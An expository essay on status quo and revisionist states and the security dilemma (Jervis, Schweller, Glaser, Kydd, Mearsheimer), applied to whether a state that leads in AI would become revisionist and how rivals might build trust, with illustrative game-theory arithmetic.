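# Status quo and revisionist states, and whether an AI leader would be revisionist

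## Status quo states, revisionist states and the security dilemma

In international relations theory, a status quo state values what it has more than what it covets and does not use force to gain more. A revisionist state values what it covets more and would use force to get it. The distinction is older than these labels. Hans Morgenthau wrote of status quo and imperialistic powers, E. H. Carr of satisfied and dissatisfied ones, and Henry Kissinger of status quo and revolutionary ones. All these pairs describe what a state wants rather than what it does. A state can try to overturn the existing order by force (revisionist behaviour) out of fear as well as a desire for more.

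The distinction matters because a policy that works with a frightened rival can be disastrous with an ambitious one. It matters most when the state being judged is strong or about to become strong, so it is relevant to any country that pulls far ahead of the rest in artificial intelligence.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Theorists call the world of states anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above the states to enforce agreements or prevent the use of force. The term does not imply chaos. A householder who fears burglars can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone, but when a state that fears attack buys weapons, its neighbours have to wonder whether it will use them against them.

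John Herz identified this predicament in a 1950 article and called it the security dilemma. Most later writers use the version in Jervis (1978), *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, in which many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. One of Jervis's examples is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain depended on sea trade and needed a fleet big enough to keep the shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid German coasts, stop German trade and cut off German colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German navy was aimed at Britain, but argues that the British overlooked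 how vulnerable German trade and colonies already were to the British navy.

Jervis compares the security dilemma to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who stay at their posts trap a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. In the version with arms, each of two states ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as both disarmed, only itself armed, both armed, and only the other armed. If these outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, a state that puts the chance of the other's restraint at p expects 4p + 1(1 − p) from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) from arming, so restraint is the better choice only if p is above one half. If staying disarmed alone would mean conquest, and is worth −5 instead of 1, p must be above seven-eighths. Each state still prefers mutual disarmament, but will arm if it sees more than a one-in-eight chance that the other will.

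The numbers are invented, but they follow Jervis's reasoning that fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more than anything else. He contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' domestic politics. Safety therefore encourages restraint, but Jervis notes that a state that is invulnerable because it is more powerful than most others does not reassure other states, since it can use its safety to exploit them.

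### Schweller's balance of interests

Jervis worked out the dilemma for states that want only to be safe. In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Randall Schweller (1994) argued that realists (the theorists who put power at the centre of international politics) had come to treat this special case as the general one. Older realists had distinguished satisfied powers from those that wanted more, but he thought their successors considered only the satisfied powers' point of view. His main target was Stephen Walt, who held that states choose their allies in response to threats and usually band together against the most dangerous one. Schweller objected that this leaves out states that ally for gain. He found the same bias in Kenneth Waltz, who held that states care first about keeping their position and therefore tend to join the weaker of two coalitions, because the stronger one threatens them. Waltz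 did allow for other goals, but only once survival was assured. Schweller replied that many states had risked their survival for gain. Mussolini's Italy sided with Hitler to gain control of the Mediterranean, not for safety. Germany supported that aim, while Britain and France did not.

Schweller proposed a measure to bring such states back into the theory. Let x be how much a state would sacrifice to extend its values, and y how much it would sacrifice to defend the values it already has. The state's interest is x − y, which is negative for a status quo state and positive for a revisionist one. He used four animals to represent types of state along this line. The figures in the table are illustrative, on a scale from 0 to 10, and based on his verbal descriptions.

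| Animal | x (extend) | y (defend) | x − y | Usual conduct | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 1 | 9 | −8 | Resists aggressors, or hopes that others will | Britain against Napoleon |
| Lamb | 1 | 2 | −1 | Appeases, follows the strong or keeps out of the way | Czechoslovakia in the 1930s |
| Jackal | 9 | 8 | +1 | Joins a stronger power for a share of the spoils | Mussolini's Italy |
| Wolf | 9 | 1 | +8 | Gambles everything on conquest | Hitler's Germany |

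Schweller does not explicitly call any state a lion. Britain comes closest, since he cites Churchill's praise of its habit of joining the weaker side against each continental conqueror. Of the four types, the wolf has the clearest example. On the eve of war, Hitler told his commanders, "We have nothing to lose; we have everything to gain," which comes close to saying that x is far greater than y.

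Schweller also argued that the stability of the whole international system depends on who holds power and what they want it for, as well as on how power is distributed. The order holds when status quo states are far stronger than revisionist ones, but will change sooner or later if a revisionist state or coalition is stronger than the order's defenders. He cites 1815, when the great powers were tired of war, accepted the settlement and could manage Europe together through the Concert of Europe. By his account, the Concert ended when a revived France stopped accepting the settlement and the Crimean War broke out.

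Schweller expected in 1994 that the major powers would again move towards a concert, because they seemed to be starting to agree on what order was acceptable. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 makes that look like a poor forecast. A defender of the theory could reply that Russia's interests changed, or that observers had misread them. But the theory is weak because it can be defended this way after the fact, while Schweller offers no way to measure x and y before a state acts. He also concedes that the labels "status quo" and "revisionist" are nebulous and hard to apply.

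The formula also gives the same score to states that would behave very differently. The lamb in the table, with x = 1 and y = 2, scores −1, and so does a state with x = 8 and y = 9. Yet the lamb will barely fight for anything, while the other state would defend itself about as hard as a lion and would also accept heavy losses to expand. Suppose that seizing a neighbouring province would mean losses of 5. The lamb leaves it alone. The province is worth 8 to the other state, which therefore has reason to seize it, but x − y still classes that state as a status quo power.

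Schweller's verbal definition gives a different answer. He says that for a status quo state, the costs of war outweigh the gains from expansion that it does not need for security. This compares x with the costs of war and leaves out y. By this definition, the state with x = 8 is a status quo state when war costs 10 and a revisionist state when war costs 5, although its desires have not changed. The subtraction gives the same result in both cases because it does not include the costs of war.

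### Glaser's three variables

Charles Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) argues that a state's strategy should depend on its motives, its material situation and its information about its rival. The theory treats each state as a single rational actor. In a 2011 summary for GW Research, Glaser admits that this does not describe states accurately, but defends it as a way to isolate the pressures that the international system puts on them.

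Glaser separates security seekers from greedy states. A security seeker wants to gain power or territory only for its own safety. A greedy state wants to expand for reasons beyond its safety, though it may want safety too. He explained in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that he chose the word "greedy" because the usual terms, "expansionist" and "aggressive", don't distinguish between these two reasons for expanding. His terms don't match Schweller's exactly. A state with x = 8 and y = 9 is a status quo state by Schweller's subtraction, but it is greedy in Glaser's sense because it would sacrifice a lot for gains it does not need.

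The material variables are power and the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Glaser thinks it a grave mistake to look at power alone. Wide oceans favour the defender. So do nuclear weapons, because even a much poorer state can use them to threaten retaliation. Two security seekers can both be safe when defence has the advantage. If attack is easy, though, forces built for protection look just like forces built for conquest, and the security dilemma becomes severe.

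A state seldom knows its rival's motives for certain, but it usually has some information about them. Washington worries more about a nuclear Iran than about Britain's long-established arsenal because it is confident that Britain is a security seeker. Glaser traces some of the deepest disagreements in American foreign policy to different beliefs about a rival's motives. During the Cold War, hawks thought the Soviet Union was highly revisionist and wanted more military strength to deter it. Doves thought Soviet policy was largely a fearful reaction to American policy and wanted to reduce that fear.

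A state that seeks only security may still expand, as a greedy state would. A country that lacks the raw materials to keep its factories running in wartime has a reason to seize the source of supply, which Jervis gives as part of the explanation for Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. A country with exposed borders may want a buffer zone, then another zone to protect the first. Arthur Balfour, the British statesman, complained that every few years he found some new area that Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept moving further from India. A state with a greedy neighbour also has a reason to take territory or weaken that neighbour, because either can make it safer.

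Greedy states and insecure states call for opposite policies. Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the standard prescription against a greedy state is to deter it by strengthening one's forces, making one's resolve plain and weakening the adversary by political and economic means. Against an insecure state, the same measures may confirm the fear that made it dangerous. It arms in response, the first state sees this as hostile, and both end up worse off. Glaser describes this in Foreign Affairs as the security dilemma, in which a state unintentionally threatens another by protecting itself.

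A rival can be both greedy and afraid. Glaser argued in a 1997 article that unilateral concessions are always a mistake with a greedy state that already feels secure. With a greedy state that is also insecure, restraint may still help, because reducing its fear can matter more than the military strength the other side gives up. Which effect is larger depends on the case.

Glaser reaches a milder conclusion than most realists. He argues that anarchy does not generally force great powers to compete, though it sometimes makes competition or even war the best choice for a state that wants only security. He also thinks that states misjudge their situation. In his view, Germany's naval race with Britain left Germany less secure than the alternatives would have, and the same was true of Japan's naval competition with the United States in the 1930s and the American build-up of multiple-warhead missiles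 in the 1970s.

### Does the dilemma need a greedy state?

In a 1996 article subtitled "What Security Dilemma?", Schweller disputed the idea that insecurity alone can lead states to war without an aggressor. He wrote that a world made up only of security seekers would be all cops and no robbers, so states would have nothing to arm against. If one state is a predator, the others are right to arm, and the conflict is not a tragic misunderstanding. In his view, the predator causes the conflict, and theorists who blame anarchy leave that cause out of their model.

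Andrew Kydd reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in "Sheep in Sheep's Clothing: Why Security Seekers Do Not Fight Each Other" (1997). Kydd took uncertainty about motives seriously but thought that peaceful states could usually overcome it. His best case is mature democracies, which argue about foreign policy in the open. A government can hardly stage a whole national debate to fool a rival, so foreigners who follow the debate learn something real about what the country wants. If Kydd is right, a rivalry that lasts for decades is some evidence that one of the parties is greedy.

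Glaser (1997) answers that uncertainty about motives, together with the security dilemma, is enough to produce competition, whether or not a predator exists. Mitzen (2006), in *Ontological Security in World Politics*, restates Schweller's point as a claim about known motives. A world of states known to be greedy is insecure and a world of states known to be security seekers is secure, but neither contains a dilemma. Actual states have to guess at each other's motives. In the stag-hunt example, a state that risks conquest if it guesses wrong will arm on a one-in-six suspicion, even when the suspicion is false.

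He adds that Germany may have reason to worry even if it knows for certain that Britain wants only safety. A state that wants only safety can still choose war to get it, and will be tempted to if it is afraid of Germany. Ending the dilemma therefore requires knowing both that the other side is a security seeker and that it is not afraid.

This is also a reason to doubt Kydd's confidence in open societies. Suppose a democracy believes its peaceful motives are obvious to everyone, and so sees no reason to hold back its arms programme. Its rival has followed the democracy's debates but remains unconvinced, so it arms as well. Because the democracy is sure the rival knew it had nothing to fear, it concludes that the rival is arming out of greed. Openness makes things worse in this case because the democracy overestimates how much the rival has learned from it.

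Schweller is right that states would have nothing to fight about if they were all harmless, knew this about one another, and were unafraid, and Glaser does not deny it. But Schweller gives no reason to expect such a demanding condition to hold just because no predator is present. The real disagreement among the three men is over how much states can learn about one another, which is a question of evidence and may have a different answer for each pair of rivals. Mitzen doubts that even perfect learning would be enough. She argues that states grow attached to settled relationships, including hostile ones, because their sense of identity depends on them, so two security seekers might hold on to a conflict they could end. She offers the Cold War and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians after the Oslo accords as illustrations, and says plainly that they do not test the idea.

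### Telling the types apart

A state's weapons and territorial expansion are unreliable evidence of its motives. Glaser lists four reasons why a state that wants only security might buy offensive weapons. Attack may be much easier than defence. The state may have promised to protect distant allies. It may need to retake ground lost at the start of a war, or it may hope to deter an attack by threatening a counter-attack. States may also expand for security, as Japan did to obtain supplies and Britain did to guard the gateways to India.

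How much an arms build-up reveals about a state's motives depends on how likely a security seeker would be to arm in the same situation. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is greedy, and then sees the rival arm. If greedy states and security seekers would each arm with probability 0.9, the build-up is no evidence either way and the estimate should stay at 30 per cent. If a security seeker would arm with a probability of only 0.3, the estimate should rise to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.21), or about 56 per cent. Analysts disagree about how a peaceful state would have behaved in the rival's place. Jervis thought that governments tend to assume the worst when they cannot read another state's forces. Glaser calls this a plain error of logic, because behaviour that is equally likely from both types should not change the estimate.

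Analysts disagree about whether the Taiwan Strait is a security dilemma, even though they are looking at the same military build-up and public statements. In early 2024 Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen argued that Washington and Taipei were doing too little to assure Beijing of their intentions. In *Scared Strait*, Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024) agreed that deterrence needs assurances as well as threats, but said the three had made a basic mistake by assuming that China, the United States and Taiwan were in a security dilemma at all.

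*Why States Become Revisionists* (Zhang 2025) reviews the recent literature and finds that scholars use "revisionist" to describe a state's preferences, its strategy, or a role that other states assign to it. That role can be self-fulfilling when other states treat a rising power as a challenger and shut it out, leaving it little choice but to become one. Zhang also notes that practically every state wants a larger share of something, and supports some rules of the existing order while working to change others. The American national security strategy of 2022 called powers with a revisionist foreign policy the most pressing strategic challenge. By a count that Zhang cites, the United States itself carried out 188 military interventions between 1992 and 2017, against 46 during the Cold War. Whether those interventions defended the order or revised it depends largely on which meaning of "revisionist"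 one uses.

Inferences about a state's motives also become less reliable over time. Jervis notes that leaders who are sincerely content today cannot bind their successors, and new opportunities can change what a state wants. A correct reading of a rival's motives may therefore be out of date in a few years, so a cautious government will stay somewhat guarded even toward a state it trusts.

Realists disagree about whether states can learn each other's motives. Offensive realists think the lack of a world government drives every great power to seek as much power as it can. According to *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, an article in the journal International Security, they hold that states cannot know each other's motives. Defensive realists, who think states can often be safe with less power, reply that a state can reveal its motives by changing its military posture. The article says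 defensive realists have not fully explained when this works. By the arithmetic above, it works only if a greedy state would be much less willing to make the change.

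## Would a state that leads in AI become revisionist?

The more power a lead in AI would bring, the more it might tempt a state to become revisionist. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the "dominance doctrine", the belief that whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Such an advantage is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. On this view, a small lead grows once AI systems do most AI research themselves, and the leader also uses those systems to develop weapons until it can disarm its opponents with little effort or risk.

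### What a decisive advantage would require

In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner says he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War, because automated researchers would fit decades of military research into a few years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

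Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, and a rival that has them is much harder to defeat. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would be decisive only if it both improved military power very suddenly, since rivals could match or sabotage a gradual improvement, and undermined nuclear retaliation. Aschenbrenner expects it to do both. He suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, that millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more careful. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries in most ways while their nuclear deterrents still work, from a "strategic monopoly", which would leave rivals at that state's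 mercy. A cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure might bring subnuclear dominance, but only a strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will give any state a strategic monopoly. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he notes that the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, but still cannot safely invade it. For that to change, he argues, artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans) would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. A first strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse against the real target, and the defender can add decoys,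 move its forces at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in along drug routes. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Fearon adds, they could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

Invented figures can illustrate how hard the task is. If a rival has 200 nuclear weapons and a strike has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one independently, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. A missile defence that stopped nine out of ten surviving weapons would raise the attacker's chance of escaping unharmed to about 82 per cent. Aschenbrenner is right that attack and defence together achieve much more than either alone, but the attacker would still run nearly a one-in-five risk of a nuclear explosion on its own soil. It would also have to rely on percentages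 that no realistic test could confirm.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees with Fearon about nuclear deterrence and expects rivals to find ways to counter new conventional weapons, as both sides in Ukraine have countered drones with jamming and nets. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. New weapons also need factories and trained units, so a lead of a few months looks hard to exploit, except perhaps in cyberwarfare.

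Fearon has the stronger argument when a rival has nuclear forces and keeps adapting them. He admits he would have no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, and that AI could improve the odds of a first strike until the other side adjusted. His argument also gives little reassurance to the great majority of states, which have no nuclear weapons.

### Cheap war, growing ambition and a closing lead

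By Schweller's verbal definition, AI could make a state revisionist just by reducing the losses it would suffer in a war. Suppose a state wants a neighbour's province for reasons beyond safety and values it at 5, and AI cuts the losses from conquering it from 20 to 2 on the same scale. In Glaser's terms, the state was greedy all along, and AI only removed the obstacle. A peaceful record from the years when conquest would have meant losses of 20 is therefore weak evidence of what the state will do when the losses are 2.

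Azerbaijan's war for Nagorno-Karabakh fits this pattern. Azerbaijan had wanted the territory back since losing control of it in the 1990s, and Fearon credits its early use of drones with helping it succeed. He thinks the first states to use AGI on the battlefield might make similar gains against non-nuclear opponents. The war is not a clear example of revisionism, since most governments recognised the land as Azerbaijan's, but it does show a state going to war for something it had long wanted once its military means improved.

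To gain from expansion, a state must be able to rule the territory it conquers. Weisiger notes that the United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Even if conquest were easy, a province would not be worth taking if ruling it took more resources than it provided. AI might make ruling easier too. Aschenbrenner describes robotic police, mass surveillance and near-perfect lie detection that would let a dictator rule at home without fear of revolt. If these tools also worked on an occupied population, the American experience in Afghanistan and Iraq would be much less relevant. A state that leads in AI might also be able to get what it wanted by threats, without occupying anything.

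A state's ambitions can also grow with its success. The United States entered the Korean War in 1950 to save South Korea, but after the landing at Inchon turned the war in its favour, it tried to unite the peninsula, which brought China into the fighting. Even Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win the AI race, writes of the "terrible temptation" to use superintelligence to crush opposition and lock in a plan for humanity. But success does not always have this effect. After unifying Germany in 1871, Bismarck called it a satiated power and spent much of the next two decades trying to preserve peace in Europe.

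Katzke and Futerman give a reason to think AI would make a state's ambitions more likely to grow. A system powerful enough to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it enormous power at home and make a coup much easier. The government that won the race might therefore not be the one that decided how to use the victory. It would then be harder than it is now to predict a country's aims from its democratic past.

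A state that wants only its own safety may also use force if it expects its lead to disappear. Suppose that stopping a rival's AI programme now would mean a loss of 10 units for the leader. If the leader waits, there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival catches up, and if the rival then proves aggressive, the leader would lose 100. Waiting is worse than acting if the leader puts the chance of aggression above 20 per cent. If the rival has only a 5 per cent chance of catching up, the expected loss from waiting is at most 5, and the leader has no reason to strike. The dominance doctrine therefore has a mixed effect on a security seeker, because believing that a lead grows by itself removes the urgency to act, but believing that the loser faces ruin increases it. Against a nuclear-armed rival, acting could bring a loss far greater than 10, and waiting would usually be wiser.

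This kind of coercion already appears in plans for an American victory. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. Once the outcome was clear, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a guarantee of non-interference if China accepted limits on dangerous AI. Amadori and colleagues describe a harsher possibility, in which the winner shuts down all other AI programmes by threat or attack. Either policy might come from fear alone, but shutting down other states' programmes by force would be revisionist whatever the motive, and the targeted states would find it hard to tell whether fear was the only motive.

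### Offensive realism and the oceans

Offensive realists think every great power is under this kind of pressure all the time. John Mearsheimer set out the theory in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), starting from five assumptions:

- No authority stands above states.
- Great powers have some ability to attack one another.
- No state can be certain of another's intentions.
- Survival is every great power's main goal.
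- Great powers act rationally.

Mearsheimer concludes that the surest way to survive is to be the strongest, and that every great power is therefore revisionist unless it already dominates its own region. A regional hegemon wants to keep what it has and to stop other states from dominating their own regions. His only modern example is the United States, which dominates the Americas. *The Best Defense*, an article in the National Interest, explains that he does not claim all states seek hegemony all the time. Most lack the means, and a failed attempt could cost them the position they have. In his theory, states hold back mainly because they are weak, and a large lead in AI would remove that restraint.

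Mearsheimer thought that a regional hegemon would stop at its own region because armies cannot easily cross an ocean to conquer another great power. Cyberattacks can easily cross oceans, but troops, machines and supplies still have to travel by sea or air, so subnuclear dominance would leave much of this barrier in place. A strategic monopoly would make the oceans almost irrelevant, since a state that could disarm its rivals could dictate terms without landing an army. Mearsheimer made an exception for a state with clear nuclear superiority, which he thought could achieve global hegemony, but he considered such superiority unlikely.

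Christopher Layne, another realist, rejects the idea that oceans restrained the United States. He argues that it has sought hegemony overseas since the 1940s, in Western Europe, East Asia and the Persian Gulf. If Layne is right, security at home is a poor reason to expect that the United States would be satisfied as the AI leader.

Tinnirello (2019), in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, applied offensive realism to AI and global hegemony. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite that chapter in arguing that a state with a decisive advantage could turn international anarchy into a hierarchy. Mearsheimer's first assumption, that the international system is anarchic, would then no longer hold. A state that nobody could challenge would gain no further safety by expanding, so if it kept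 expanding, greed would be a better explanation than fear. Even if it were content with what it had, it might still crush any state that tried to catch up, so other states would have little reason to feel reassured.

The usual objection to offensive realism is that trying to win hegemony is dangerous, even if having it may be safe. Mearsheimer's main examples of states that tried are Napoleonic France, Germany under Wilhelm II and under Hitler, Imperial Japan and the United States. Only the United States succeeded, and its neighbours were unusually weak. This is a strong argument against most bids for hegemony, but it depends on the bids being dangerous, so earlier failures would not deter a leader convinced that AI had made its own bid safe.

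### Satisfied leaders and the American nuclear monopoly

Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski developed in the 1950s, suggests instead that a leading state would support the status quo. The leading state usually built the existing order and benefits from it, so Organski expected challenges to come from rising states that had no part in writing the rules. The United States fits the description of a satisfied leader fairly well, given its alliances, currency and influence in international institutions. China fits less well, because others built most of the order in which it grew rich. A state that benefits from the present rules has more to lose from upheaval, but it may still want more, and a large enough lead in AI could lead it to see even a favorable order as a constraint.

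The closest historical test is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during that time, although Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed doing so. In 1946 it offered to put atomic energy under international control, on terms that Moscow rejected. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and the United States responded to the blockade with an airlift. American leaders knew that the monopoly would end, so their restraint counts against the idea that a state that expects to lose its lead must attack.

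The American nuclear monopoly is weaker evidence about whether a state would start a war it could win easily. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could probably have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. The monopoly was never a decisive strategic advantage, so the case cannot show what Washington would have done if victory had been quick and safe. The United States was not passive, either. It kept bases overseas and joined a military alliance with Western Europe, which Organski's followers could call building an order and Layne calls a bid for hegemony. But many Europeans wanted the Americans there, so coercion is a poor description of most of what the United States did.

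A single case involving a war-weary democracy can refute the claim that a great lead always makes a state revisionist, but it cannot show how often one does. Weisiger points out that states with nuclear weapons have often struggled against opponents without them, so he doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would win a state its everyday disputes. An AI leader might also struggle to win such disputes, unless its weapons were easier to use than nuclear ones. Weapons that could disable an army without killing many civilians would be a more credible threat than the atomic bomb has been.

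### What the United States and China appear to want

American officials openly speak of dominance in AI. An executive order of January 2025 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the AI Action Plan of that July called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Rendall and colleagues quote a later statement by President Trump that whoever wins AI wins. But the executive order's aims include economic competitiveness and national security, and much of the policy concerns industry and exports. A security seeker that feared a Chinese lead might use the same words as a greedy state. The language therefore shows that Washington wants to lead in AI, but it is little evidence of what Washington would do with that lead.

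The evidence on China is about whether it is trying to build superintelligence at all, which is a different question. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to build it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, had earlier called the race narrative "the most dangerous fiction" and found little sign that China was seeking a decisive advantage through superintelligence. But in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he finds it plausible that AI will at some point let a leader keep and consolidate its advantage indefinitely. CNAS reports that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

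These findings don't show that China would be a satisfied leader. A government can ignore superintelligence and still want Taiwan, and it could take the lead in AI through ordinary industrial policy. But the findings do weaken the argument that the United States has to race because China is already racing. Even so, CNAS advises Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. The same report recommends diplomatic channels with Beijing. After Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, they told their representatives to set up a channel.

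### Why security seekers might still race

Katzke and Futerman assume that states want survival and security above all. They adopt this assumption from advocates of an American race to build superintelligence, who say that the United States must win to protect itself, in order to show that the race is self-defeating on its supporters' own terms. In one of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build the system instead, an outcome it considers just as bad. A state that cares only about its own survival would therefore go ahead.

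They nevertheless argue that rivals can escape the race, because it resembles the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table reverses the last two figures, which does not match their description of the game.) If p is the chance that the other state will hold back, the expected payoff is 10p for restraint and 2p + (1 − p) for racing. Restraint is therefore better whenever p is above one-ninth, a threshold low enough to make cooperation look easy.

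The result depends heavily on the payoff assigned to being the only one to hold back. Katzke and Futerman treat being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case, so 0 seems a mild figure for it. If it is worth −50, p must exceed about 86 per cent. They could fairly reply that a mutual race might be nearly as ruinous, given the risks of war and of losing control of the AI. If a mutual race is worth −40, the threshold falls to about 56 per cent, still far above one-ninth.

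Their hope of cooperation also depends on the states being security seekers. Suppose the original payoffs hold, except that winning alone is worth 12 to a greedy state, because it wants to rule others and not just be safe from them. Racing is then its best choice even if it is sure that the other side will hold back. Its promise of restraint can't be relied on unless it can be enforced, and a security seeker that suspects it is facing a greedy state has a reason to race as well.

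## How a leading state could show that it is not revisionist

Suspicion can push even security-seeking states into a race, so a leading state has good reason to reduce its rivals' suspicion. It can try to change what they believe about its motives, or it can limit the harm it could do to them if they misjudged those motives.

### How much trust cooperation requires

The trust thresholds in the stag hunt and the AI race all follow from one formula. A state gets R if both cooperate, T if it competes while the other cooperates, P if both compete, and S if it cooperates while the other competes. A security seeker prefers R to T, so it should cooperate if the chance that the other will do so is at least

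(P − S) ÷ ((P − S) + (R − T)).

With the illustrative payoffs R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, a state has to be at least 67 per cent sure that its rival will cooperate before it cooperates itself. If fear of a decisive strategic advantage lowers S to −10, the threshold rises to 92 per cent, even if the rival's aims have not changed.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their argument, like Katzke and Futerman's hope of escaping the race, depends on both governments being security seekers that trust each other enough.

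Acharya and Ramsay (2013) give a formal reason to doubt that it would help a leading state to announce that its intentions are peaceful. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* models two states that would both like to cooperate as long as defence has the advantage over attack. Each state's reading of which has the advantage is slightly unreliable. A state whose reading clearly favours attack will arm. A state whose reading is somewhat more favourable to defence also arms, because it worries that the other has seen the worse reading, and the same worry leads a state with a still better reading to arm. As a result, neither state cooperates, however good its reading. In the paper's simplest examples, this happens whenever the trust threshold is above one half, and letting one of the states send messages beforehand makes no difference.

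Real governments don't follow chains of doubt that long, and Acharya and Ramsay treat these chains as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions. But the doubt that starts the chain is realistic for AI, because nobody yet knows whether AI will favour attack or defence.

### Kydd's reassurance game

Kydd argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that states can show their motives through actions that the wrong kind of state would find too expensive to copy. His game runs as follows:

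1. Each state knows whether it is itself a security seeker or greedy, but knows only the chance, t, that the other is a security seeker.
2. Both choose at the same time whether to cooperate on a first issue.
3. Each sees what the other did and revises its opinion.
4. Both choose again, this time on the main issue.

Greedy and security-seeking states lose equally if they cooperate and their partner does not, but only a greedy state does better by exploiting a cooperative partner than by cooperating with it. Security seekers are therefore more willing to take a risk for mutual cooperation, and Kydd's main result is that reassurance can work when they are. The first issue has to be important enough that a greedy state will exploit its partner, but minor enough that a security seeker can bear the loss if it is exploited.

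Suppose a security seeker's payoffs on the main issue are 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for exploiting its partner, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. A greedy state's payoffs are the same, except that it gets 3 for exploiting its partner and 2 for mutual cooperation. The first issue has the same payoffs multiplied by α, and t is the probability that the other state is a security seeker. A greedy state that pretends to be peaceful on the first issue gives up α, whichever type it meets. If it fools a security seeker, it gets 3 on the main issue instead of 1, so pretending is not worthwhile if α is at least 2t. A security seeker that cooperates first loses α if the other state is greedy and gains α + 2 if it is not, so it should take the risk if t(α + 2) is at least (1 − t)α.

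If t is one-third, both conditions hold when α is between two-thirds and 2. If t is one-tenth, α has to be between 0.20 and 0.25. A suitable first step exists at any level of trust above zero, as Kydd claims, but deeply suspicious states have a very narrow range to choose from.

Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took a series of steps in the late 1980s, many of them unilateral, that an expansionist Soviet leader would have avoided. In later work, Kydd called the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles the first important costly signal. In 1988 Ronald Reagan said in Red Square that his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to another era. But American trust had started to grow before the treaty. Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986 and then let many more Soviet Jews emigrate. Reforms like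 these gave the West almost nothing to exploit, so they carried less military risk than cutting missiles.

### The game in a laboratory

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's game on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates. They paired the players at random and assigned each one a type, "benign" or "hostile". The payoffs were the ones used above, at a third of a dollar per point. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. After the first round, players saw their partner's move and earned 50 cents if they guessed the partner's type correctly. The experiment produced 8,046 observations.

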